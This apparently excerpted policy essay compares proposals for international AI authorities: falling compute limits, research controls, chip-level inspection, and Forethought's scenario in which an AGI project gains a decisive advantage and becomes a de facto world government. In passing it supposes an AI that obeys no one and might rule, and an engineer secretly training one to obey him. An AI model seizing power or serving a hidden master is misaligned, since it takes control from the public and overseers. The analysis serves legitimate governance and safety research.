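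How quickly an authority's sanctions take effect matters as much as how far they reach. AI chips usually last a few years, so a country under an import ban would keep most of its computing power for a while and could negotiate or look for other suppliers. It would not have that time if the authority could switch off chips remotely, which the superintelligence treaty lists as a possible verification method, or revoke access to a model, as Bayer proposes. In 2015, the European Central Bank put Greece under severe pressure within days. A treaty could let an authority refuse a country new chips but forbid it to disable the ones the country already has. That would protect members' independence, but it would also let a violator continue for years.

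The usual proposal for limiting this power is to prevent whoever inspects a country from also controlling its supplies. Governments have tried this with nuclear technology. The IAEA inspects, while supplier countries coordinate export controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and neither body has become a general government.

The separation has to work in practice, however. Belfield puts his agency and his chip agreement in different institutions, but a country that lost the agency's certificate would also lose its chip imports, so the officials who issue certificates would in effect control those imports. Exporting governments could keep the functions apart by voting on each cut-off themselves, after hearing the country's reply. They would act more slowly, and powerful exporters might protect their allies, as Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. Scher and colleagues combine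 the functions in one technical body, whose divisions for chip tracking, chip use, research controls and legal compliance are all under one director.

### Controls on research and researchers

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods would undermine its compute limits. The restrictions would cover research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, research that would make the treaty harder to verify, and the design of more efficient AI chips. They would not cover work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

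Members could not fund, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, so the rules could apply to university lectures. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors inside organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people. The main AI hardware companies have around a million employees, though few of them do crucial research. In a footnote, the drafters suggest that members might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

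An agency with a mandate to "prevent dangerous AI" would have to infer such powers from that phrase. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues lists them, so parliaments would know what they were accepting. But it also lets the technical body's research division change the definition of restricted research, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes. The draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* starts with a wider definition, which includes all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Under either draft, research that scientists had done legally for years could become an offence without a new treaty.

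Scher and colleagues find their main precedents in the United States. A 1946 law made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether this violated freedom of speech, because the government dropped its best-known case, against a magazine, in 1979. A gentler precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Paying AI researchers to change fields would be much less intrusive than monitoring their jobs, but it would not stop those who cared more about the research than the salary.

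A common proposal for protecting individuals is to regulate states rather than firms or people. An international body would check whether a country had suitable laws, and national police and courts would enforce them. Scher and colleagues partly adopt this approach by leaving penalties to national agencies. A researcher could then appeal to a judge, as Kadi did in the EU's courts. Researchers would have much less protection in a country without independent courts, where the treaty would give the government a new and respectable reason to question them.

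Limiting an international body to judging countries' laws, as the Financial Action Task Force does with banking, does not always keep its mandate narrow. The task force began in 1989 with money laundering, mainly from the drug trade. It added the financing of terrorism in 2001 and later the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It has no founding treaty and cannot fine anyone, but banks around the world treat customers from the countries on its lists with suspicion. An AI certification body could expand in the same way if importers and investors relied on its certificates. It would still be far from a world state, because member governments would choose its new tasks.

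### Why a compute limit keeps falling

A limit on compute stands in for a limit on ability, because nobody can measure a model's ability before the model exists. Suppose a treaty sets the limit at C operations because a model trained with more would be dangerous. If better methods divide the compute needed for the same ability by g every year, the limit has to fall to C/gᵗ after t years.

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that g is about 3. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall in cost every two years, which gives a g of about 3.2. With C at 10²⁵ and g at 3, the limit after five years is 10²⁵ divided by 243, or about 4 × 10²².

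The table below shows what hardware a developer would need to reach the limit in three months. It uses Scher and colleagues' figures for the speed and 2025 price of an H100.

| Years after signing | Limit in operations | Chips needed | Approximate cost of chips | Who is newly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 1,300 | $40 million | AI companies and national supercomputing centres |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 48 | $1.5 million | Start-ups and large universities |
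| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 5 or 6 | $170,000 | University departments, small firms and hospital research groups |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 1 | $30,000 | Individuals |

So an authority that began by supervising a few dozen organisations could be responsible for many thousands within five years. Cheaper chips would make this happen sooner. The result also depends heavily on g. If g were 2, the limit after five years would be about 3 × 10²³, and the authority could still leave most universities alone. If g were 5, the limit would fall to about 3 × 10²¹, which is already within an individual's reach.

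The value of 3 may now be too low. Scher and colleagues expect progress to speed up as AI systems take over AI research. Improvement can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

This explains why the proposal would restrict research. If no one improved the methods, g would be 1 and the limit could stay where it was. If g were 3, the proposed limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to 10²² in just over four years, which would forbid all the training that inspectors could approve under the original limit. A treaty that aims to prevent a fixed level of ability therefore has to control either more and more computers or what researchers do, a choice that uranium inspectors have never faced.

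Belfield would keep the agency small by raising his threshold over time, so that it catches only the few largest training runs. But the agency would then stop controlling models with dangerous abilities once they became cheap to train. This is reasonable if society can adapt in the meantime, for example by repairing the software that an AI system could attack, but a poor choice if a cheap model can help someone start a pandemic.

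Rules on training may also stop being enough. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can do much of the work of AI research, an authority would also have to control how people use them. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable of doing that much. If the models of late 2026 are, an authority created by a treaty signed now would need to supervise some of what people ask AI to do, including at companies that have never trained a model.

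A limit that had been lowered could rise again if AI became safer, but someone would have to decide when. Finke suggests that the members set up a new organisation, which would work out the conditions after a fixed period. He recognises that some people may work to keep the restrictions even after safe development becomes possible. The organisation's staff could be among them, since they would be deciding when most of their jobs should end. It would be safer to let the staff advise and leave the decision to governments.

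### Inspections that disclose only compliance

As the limit falls and inspectors visit more places, what they learn there matters more. Ideally they would learn only whether a data centre had obeyed the rules. Belfield describes one method, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip being used for an undeclared training run may not respond in time. The auditor learns whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

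Such a system would protect a hospital's records and a company's designs even if the inspectors became hostile, but it is largely untested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main international proposals all depend on technology that is not yet good enough, including privacy-preserving checks and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring on the chips themselves would take two to five years to develop, and they want inspectors in the buildings until then.

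Rules can provide some of this protection before the technology exists, but the two versions of the superintelligence treaty make opposite choices. Under the companion draft, the agency would keep what it learned about a declared training run to itself unless it found a violation. Scher and colleagues' draft would have the technical body pass everything, unfiltered, to the United States and China, because neither would trust a summary. A small country's AI company would then in effect be showing its code and data to two foreign governments whose own companies compete with it.

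Negotiators could combine the approaches by letting the two powers see everything about each other's training runs but only the result for other countries' runs. Other countries would probably accept this more readily than full disclosure. The two powers might not, since each would worry about secret work in the territory of the other's allies.

### A network in place of one overseer

*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) responds to the September call for an international institution. Komaitis would rather not create a central authority. He supports mandatory testing before release, but wants many national and regional institutes to do it, using common methods and sharing their results.

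His model is the internet, which no single organisation runs. One organisation develops technical standards, others hand out network numbers in their regions, and another coordinates domain names. After a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, governments, companies and universities set up their own response teams. A forum began to connect these teams in 1990, but no global security authority emerged.

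A network like this would score very low on the six tests. No institute could decide the limits of the others' powers, and a country that left would keep its own experts. The network would also help make governments less dependent on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies, a problem the draft treaties mostly neglect. Komaitis writes that a researcher in Nairobi may notice risks that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses.

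Separate institutions have coordinated the internet worldwide for decades, but they have mostly dealt with problems that every participant wanted to solve, since a network that ignores the standards cuts itself off. A company or country that is ahead in AI may gain by ignoring advice from Komaitis's network. Komaitis notes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. His network could warn the world about a dangerous model, but it would need governments to stop the developer, and nobody has tested whether they would act on such a warning.

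The network could also become more centralised than he intends. He wants institutes to be accredited so that companies can trust them with access to their most advanced systems, and some office would have to grant that accreditation. If governments later refused to buy AI that an accredited institute had not tested, the accrediting office would have much the same power as Belfield's agency, but no treaty would limit what it could do.

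## Scenario reasoning: when a control body would hold decisive power

Most of the draft treaties would create a body that restrains AI built by others. A body that built the strongest AI itself would have no close precedent, so the case for fearing it rests on a scenario. In another scenario, dangerous AI becomes cheap enough for anyone to build, and governments might be able to stop people from building it only by watching everyone. Neither scenario has happened, and how plausible each one is depends on its assumptions.

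### How an AI project could become a government

*AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes the first scenario in some detail. It argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, at lower cost.

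1. The project must decide whom its AI obeys. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would settle whatever the AI's written rules leave unclear and could change those rules.
2. The AI speeds up AI research so much that AGI soon leads to superintelligence, a process known as an intelligence explosion.
3. The gains stay inside the project, which does not need outsiders in order to keep improving.
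4. Other countries and companies fail to stop it in time.
5. The project then has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. It might give power back, but that would be its own choice.

Forethought suggests that such a project might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and sabotage any rival AI. It calls this speculative and gives no probability for the whole chain, which is less likely than any single step. If each of the four steps had an 80 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the project would have about a 41 percent chance of ending up in charge. At 50 percent each, the chance would be about 6 percent.

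### What would break the chain

The board would lose control if the AI did not reliably obey anyone, though the AI might then rule instead. The board could also lose control to one of its own staff, such as an engineer who secretly trained the AI to obey him. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists internal power grabs among the crises that such a project should plan for, along with theft of the model and threats of military action. A better way to limit the board's power is to give the AI rules that the board cannot change by itself.

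The explosion might also be slow or small. Experiments take time and chip factories take years to build, and Forethought accepts that such bottlenecks could let competitors catch up and governments adjust.

At the end of 2026, competing AI developers are close in capability. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on sale to the public. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between such open-weight models and the leaders at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The leading companies may be even closer to one another. In a joint statement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

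No project has a decisive advantage now, but a three-month lead would matter much more during an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the example of methods that become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold every year, a three-month lead is equivalent to having about a third more compute. At the rate in Forethought's example, it would be equivalent to having about 18 times as much. The closeness of today's rivals is therefore weak evidence about how close they would be in that scenario. An open-weight model would also be of limited help to a country with too few chips to run many copies of it.

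Outsiders can also check a project's power. A government can monitor a private company and seize it if necessary. Other countries could threaten a government project with war, or refuse to supply parts for chipmaking until it shared its model. Forethought points out that these threats would work less well against a consortium, which would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. On this account, an international project is more likely than a private one to become a world government. A country that joins stops being an outside check, so its joining makes the project safer only if it becomes an effective check from inside.

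A reader of the online version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a multilateral project would find it hard, if not impossible, to keep its technology from leaking. If that is right, the project is unlikely to rule the world, but it will also have failed to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands.

### Forethought's remedies

Forethought does not conclude that governments should leave AGI alone. It asks which features would become more desirable if people took the scenario seriously.

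The proposal would have governments lead the project, because corporate boards were not designed to exercise political power. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once the AGI worked. The proposal would also have several governments share control, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

It would limit control to democracies, partly because the United States would not give up enough power for anything wider. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project.

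Another argument for democracies is weaker. Forethought says that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone adds only one. By that measure, a dictator who shared power with nine friends would achieve as much as a coalition that extended the vote from 800 million people to 8 billion, because both are tenfold increases.

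Countries would have different voting weights, and those weights would be fixed. If the weights changed with population, a country could win control by growing fast, perhaps by creating digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought admits that fixed weights could eventually become very unfair.

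Countries outside the project would get a share of its profits and a promise that it would not violate their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. These risks give the project a good reason to make the promise, but no reason to keep it once outsiders can no longer harm the project.

The companion note turns these ideas into a plan with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and could take most decisions alone. The other founders would together hold 15 percent, countries in good standing would receive 10 percent, and other countries and companies could buy the rest. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include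 the AI's basic rules, the release of models, the standing of non-members and amendments to the treaty.

Forethought's summary includes a requirement that six of the nine founders agree, but its draft treaty text does not, and the project would be much less safe without it. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent on sale and the count excluded their shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, enough to pass every major decision by itself, including a change to the treaty. The draft's list of major decisions also omits changes to the limit on how much compute members may use without permission, so an ordinary majority might be able to lower that limit.

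The plan's physical safeguards matter more than its votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut the centres down. Each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model, and nobody could put the parts together unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This resembles the 1946 proposal that the Atomic Development Authority spread its plants among nations. However, a running model has to be in usable form somewhere, so the safeguards would depend on hardware the host country could not open and switches it could not disconnect.

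### Intelsat's two charters

The model for this plan is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other countries. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements.

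The interim terms favoured the Americans, who had 60.1 percent of the votes, based on expected use, and could never fall below 50.5 percent. COMSAT managed the system. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent of the votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly that much between them, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice members took most decisions unanimously.

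In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent charter later. Talks began in 1969, the year the satellites reached global coverage, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. Those systems and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

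Intelsat is the plan's best precedent, because a dominant country accepted a time limit on its dominance and then honoured it. But it fits AGI badly in one respect that may outweigh the rest. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could wait for their bargaining position to improve, and the United States could trade away future influence that it expected to lose anyway. In Forethought's scenario, the project's lead over everyone else grows, and perhaps its strongest member's lead does too. Forethought notes that the United States might be less willing to make the same trade if it expected its dominance to increase.

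Intelsat's members also kept ways to resist it that the users of an AGI might not have. They could own and operate the ground stations in their countries, and a satellite is of little use without a station to receive its signal. Intelsat could not stop a company from laying a cable, whereas members of the AGI project would have to give up their own frontier training unless the project approved it.

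On the other hand, the allies have more to bargain with at the start. The United States could launch satellites without them, but it depends on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan to make advanced chips. Once the project had enough chips, this leverage would shrink. Forethought's draft would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. If an intelligence explosion took one year, talks on those arrangements could open after the other members had lost most of their leverage. It would be safer to set the deadline before AGI, at an agreed level of capability, and to require the project to stop training if the members missed it.

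### An earlier plan for a single laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a stricter monopoly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would order cloud companies to block any other training run above about 10²⁴ operations, keep a directory of chips, and deny chips to countries that did not join. They would lower the limit as methods improved.

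MAGIC would move slowly on purpose. Its researchers would start with models no more capable than those of 2023, try to prove them safe, and make them more capable only if they succeeded. Forethought's project would instead pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it could pause later. MAGIC would have a wider legal monopoly but would be less likely to gain a sudden, overwhelming lead. If it kept the rest of the world at the level of 2023, though, it could gain an overwhelming lead slowly.

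MAGIC would also be very secretive. Staff would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for disclosing classified information, and MAGIC would vet research before sharing it even with member countries. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they would make it hard for members to notice if the laboratory were being misused. *Taking control* (2023) promises democratic oversight of MAGIC and says innovation could go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe and beneficial. It does not specify which leaders would decide, or by what vote. Hausenloy and colleagues would open membership to all countries and share the benefits among them, but they give no voting rule and set aside how to enforce the ban. The voting rule and the means of enforcement would determine whether MAGIC was a laboratory owned jointly by its members or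 a government controlled by a single party.

### Watching everyone

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A world state with no rivals in space would be a singleton, but so would a superintelligent machine that nobody could overpower, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced.

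Bostrom thinks that life from Earth will probably form a singleton eventually. A good one could end arms races and prevent one country from seizing a decisive advantage. But if a singleton went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it. It would not face the pressures that can correct a failing state, such as competitors gaining ground, people emigrating, and reformers pointing to a better-run country.

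He also warns against assuming that a singleton would try to expand its powers as large bureaucracies do. A machine might enforce a few background rules and otherwise leave people alone. That is a fair reply to the claim that every powerful body inevitably expands its mandate, but it offers little comfort, since nobody could stop the machine if it did expand its powers.

In 2019 Bostrom gave a reason why people might want such power. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* summarises his argument, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless or useful, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He counts the death of 15 percent of humanity as such destruction. If the urn contains a black ball, he argues, the world needs policing good enough to stop any individual and global governance strong enough to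 stop any state.

The demand for near-perfect policing comes from the size of the world's population. If one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, that is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion, and police who stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck, with cameras and microphones whose recordings computers check for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost less than 1 percent of world output, at about $140 per person a year.

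Bostrom called the vulnerable world a reason for governments to build this system, but left open whether the danger of oppression was a stronger reason against it.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* replies that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This helps if a catastrophe needs many participants, but hardly at all if eight are enough. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and, according to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, warns against relying too much on governance. With other defences in place, policing could also miss a few attackers without fatal results. Better vaccines could make an engineered disease survivable, and companies could repair the software that a hostile AI might attack.

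For AI, the argument depends on how many people could build the dangerous system. As long as training one takes a billion-dollar data centre, inspectors need to watch only a small number of buildings. But if the compute needed keeps falling threefold every year, individuals could afford the same training within about a decade. To prevent every such run, an authority would then need something like Bostrom's surveillance necklace, or at least control over every powerful computer. A treaty can avoid this by limiting the authority's powers to data centres in advance, though its members would then have to accept some danger from smaller machines.

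### Caplan's five percent

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government created to prevent doomsday could be worse than the dangers it was meant to address. On Econlib (2008), he quotes his own estimate of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He particularly fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday could become the reason for creating such a government.

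His explanation of why it might last is more useful than the number. Totalitarian states have tended to soften when a new generation of leaders took over. On Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that such states cannot isolate their future leaders from the outside world without falling dangerously behind freer countries. A world government would have no freer countries to fall behind, so he saw it as the great political danger, and he saw any solution to the problem of succession as the great technological danger. AI could provide one, since a ruler could train a system to carry out his policies after his death instead of trusting an heir.

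*Stable totalitarianism*, a career-advice overview, replies that the path to such a regime requires several unlikely steps. The regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by capturing a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. An AI authority would shorten this path only if capturing it gave the regime most of what it needed. A group that captured the only AGI project might need nothing more, but capturing an inspectorate would give it some measuring equipment and many secrets.

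Caplan's estimate of five percent over a thousand years works out to about one chance in 20,000 per year if the risk is spread evenly, and he says he has never lost a night's sleep over it. But he made the estimate long before anyone had a serious plan to build AGI, so the risk is probably not spread evenly.

### Thiel's claim about fear

Peter Thiel, the investor who cofounded Palantir, puts the fear of a world state in religious terms. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he discussed two early twentieth-century novels in which the Antichrist comes to rule the world. Neither novel explains why people would submit to him. Thiel thinks the decades since 1945 show why they might, because such a ruler could talk constantly about Armageddon and promise "peace and safety." Thiel says a government would have to monitor every keystroke in the world to stop people from programming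 dangerous AI. People also could not escape its taxes by moving away, because it would govern everywhere.

Thiel has repeated the argument since. In a 2025 interview quoted by The New World, he called one-world governance the default political solution to every existential risk. According to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, he and Sam Wolfe published an essay titled "The Pope and the Antichrist" in the religious magazine *First Things* in July 2026. The essay presents the Antichrist as a well-meaning administrator who speaks of safety, ethics and global coordination. In Thiel's account, AI safety researchers are unwittingly helping to build the institutions such a person would need.

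Thiel claims that frightened people will accept a world authority, that the authority will need universal surveillance to do its job, and that unchecked power will corrupt it. These claims do not depend on his theology.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments. That may explain why Thiel likes the argument, but it does not show the argument is wrong. Lichtenberg's better objection is that if regulators are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed, and the difference between a narrow treaty and a vague one disappears.

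According to The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel in the 2025 interview that the Antichrist might use the very tools Thiel was building. National governments already buy surveillance technology for their own reasons. Even without an AI authority, the strongest states could therefore still end up with the machinery that Thiel fears.

Thiel is also unfair to Bostrom. He says Bostrom's solution includes forcing people not to hold too diverse a set of views. Bostrom did consider changing people's motives, but thought it would offer only very partial protection.

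The historical evidence for Thiel's claim about fear is mixed. The Hoover interview includes a clip from the 1946 film *One World or None*, made when the fear of atomic war was new and intense. That fear produced only the weak IAEA, and fear of a Soviet attack never produced a European army. But within weeks, the attacks of September 2001 led the Security Council to legislate for every country. Fear seems to give great powers a short period in which they can act if they already agree, and many such periods pass with little result.

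Thiel thinks that people who do not believe in free trade should negotiate trade agreements, because believers neglect the details. Following this advice would improve an AI treaty, because a delegation that included people who dreaded a world state would probably insist on a list of the authority's powers, a way to leave the treaty and a limit on surveillance.

### If one country or company gets there first

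Defenders of an international project can answer most of these worries by arguing that if someone is going to gain decisive power through AI, a group of governments that restrain one another would be better than a single president or chief executive.

Forethought makes this case by comparing an international project with one run by the United States alone, which it thinks would carry a greater risk of dictatorship and have less legitimacy. It also expects the US government to take over a successful private project anyway, hastily and without partners, so the realistic alternative to an international project may be an American one. Compared with regulated private companies, an international project would reduce racing and leave more time to address safety problems, but it would concentrate power, and who could stop a project depends a good deal on who builds it.

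| Who builds it | Who could stop it | How that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Its own government | Officials notice too late, or seize the AI and keep it |
| The United States alone | Courts, Congress and voters at home, and rival powers abroad | Secrecy at home, and a lead too large for rivals to challenge |
| A coalition of democracies | Its members, and the countries left outside | One member dominates the rest, and outsiders lack chips |
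| MAGIC, with nearly every country in it | Its members | Its members cannot see what the laboratory is doing |

A company is the least likely of these to rule the world, since it starts with no army and is subject to a government that has one. Forethought thinks that if a company did succeed, the result could easily be rule by one person. A coalition is more likely than a company to gain decisive power but less likely to abuse it, so the comparison depends on how large each difference is.

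Suppose that without an international project, there is a 20 percent chance that one state or company becomes dominant, and a 50 percent chance that it then rules as a despot. The risk of despotism is 10 percent. Now suppose that the project doubles the chance of dominance to 40 percent, but a dominant coalition has only a 20 percent chance of becoming despotic. The risk is then 8 percent. With these invented figures, the project is the better choice, but an 8 percent risk of permanent world despotism is still too high to call safe.

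The answer reverses easily. If rivals stay close and the chance of dominance without a project is only 10 percent, the risk of going without one falls to 5 percent and the project becomes the worse choice. The narrow gaps between rivals in late 2026 give some support to the 10 percent figure. The project would also change the odds of dominance, because Forethought wants it to outspend everyone and have a monopoly. Its defenders are proposing to create decisive power, so they cannot also treat it as inevitable.

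The comparison also leaves out arrangements in which nobody gains such power. Governments could agree not to build superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues propose, or could inspect one another's data centres while several companies stayed roughly level. Both options have serious problems, since a ban needs intrusive enforcement and a close race leaves little time for safety work. Anyone who considers both hopeless has a strong reason to prefer the coalition, but if they are merely difficult, the coalition should be compared with them as well as with a lone dictator.

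Forethought itself only tentatively favours an international project. It worries that the project would be slow and bureaucratic, would be an unusual way to govern anything, and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development. Adding members would not easily remove the last worry. If a coalition of the United States and its main allies abused its power, the world would find it harder to resist than a rogue company, because most of the countries best able to resist would already be members.

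## Observed behaviour: what governments and publics accept

Governments would have to agree to create an AI authority. They would also have to agree to let it grow, unless it grew only because AI became more important while the authority's mandate stayed the same. The diplomacy of autumn 2026 is fair evidence of what governments would agree to now. Opinion surveys are weaker evidence of what their citizens would accept.

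### The September call

The leaders who signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026 want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. The last proposal in the text published by the President of Finland is that UN members should explore creating a body "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed."

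This is a modest request. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors, but it could also mean developing methods that governments would use on one another. Journalists tended to make the call sound stronger. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a body that would "verify compliance," and Roytburg wrote that the leaders had urged binding measures. The text's closest wording to a binding measure is "mandatory" testing, and it does not say who would require the tests.

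The leaders left out licensing, sanctions and force. They also left out voting rules, funding and withdrawal, as one would expect in a one-page statement. Most importantly, they did not specify who would set the capability thresholds and decide that a model had crossed one. That decision gives little power to a body that may only call a meeting. But states could later attach stronger consequences to it, just as the Security Council can impose sanctions once it finds that something threatens the peace.

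Sources disagree about how many countries signed. The original list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) also gives 20 countries. Stanciuc counted 21 a day later, perhaps because another leader had joined the call, which remained open. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) gives 22 countries, probably a count of the names.

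Which countries have not signed matters more than exactly how many have. By 22 September the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, and American and Chinese companies build most frontier models. The signatories have some leverage because they include the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML. But to use it, the Dutch government would have to apply its export controls against the wishes of the US government, with which it has usually coordinated them.

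### Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected a global scheme for AI at the United Nations, but he told the General Assembly that the United States would watch AI through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Roytburg reports that Trump had earlier claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that his administration had stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. He seems to object more to anyone outside his government holding power over AI than to the power itself.

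Reports of a later speech leave some doubt about this. Trump spoke on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation." Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation. If he said "robust," he would presumably also oppose a strict American law. "Globalist" fits his speech to the General Assembly better.

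Days before the summit, Trump's government moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). One national government therefore already has some of the coercive power that critics fear an AI authority would have.

Chinese leaders speak more warmly about international rules. Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards in July, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. That condition protects China, which has a veto in the Security Council. China can agree to general rules without giving up much, but accepting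 foreign inspectors in its data centres would be much harder.

The US and Chinese governments have made more progress with each other than through the UN. In May they agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September they set up a regular dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, in which the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence," the term Trump prefers, and the Chinese State Council calls it AI.

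It is less clear what Trump and Xi agreed when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If both sides understood the agreement that way, it goes further than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but according to EconoTimes, China's foreign ministry describes no specific safety mechanism. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*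 (2026)).

An incident channel gives no one power over anyone else. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 never became an authority. Still, these talks are a reason to doubt that Trump's speech rejected every arrangement. Under the strict treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China would run the authority jointly, each with a veto. A president who opposes "globalist" schemes might accept that more readily than a body in which countries such as Kenya and Latvia also vote.

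### Paris: standards under national control

On 9 November a group of leaders and chief executives signed a declaration in Paris that gives a better idea of what governments will agree to. The companies promised to disclose the known risks of their models and to build mechanisms for shutting the models down. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities," under the oversight of those authorities. The signatories also agreed to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would help, but they did not propose a new international institution.

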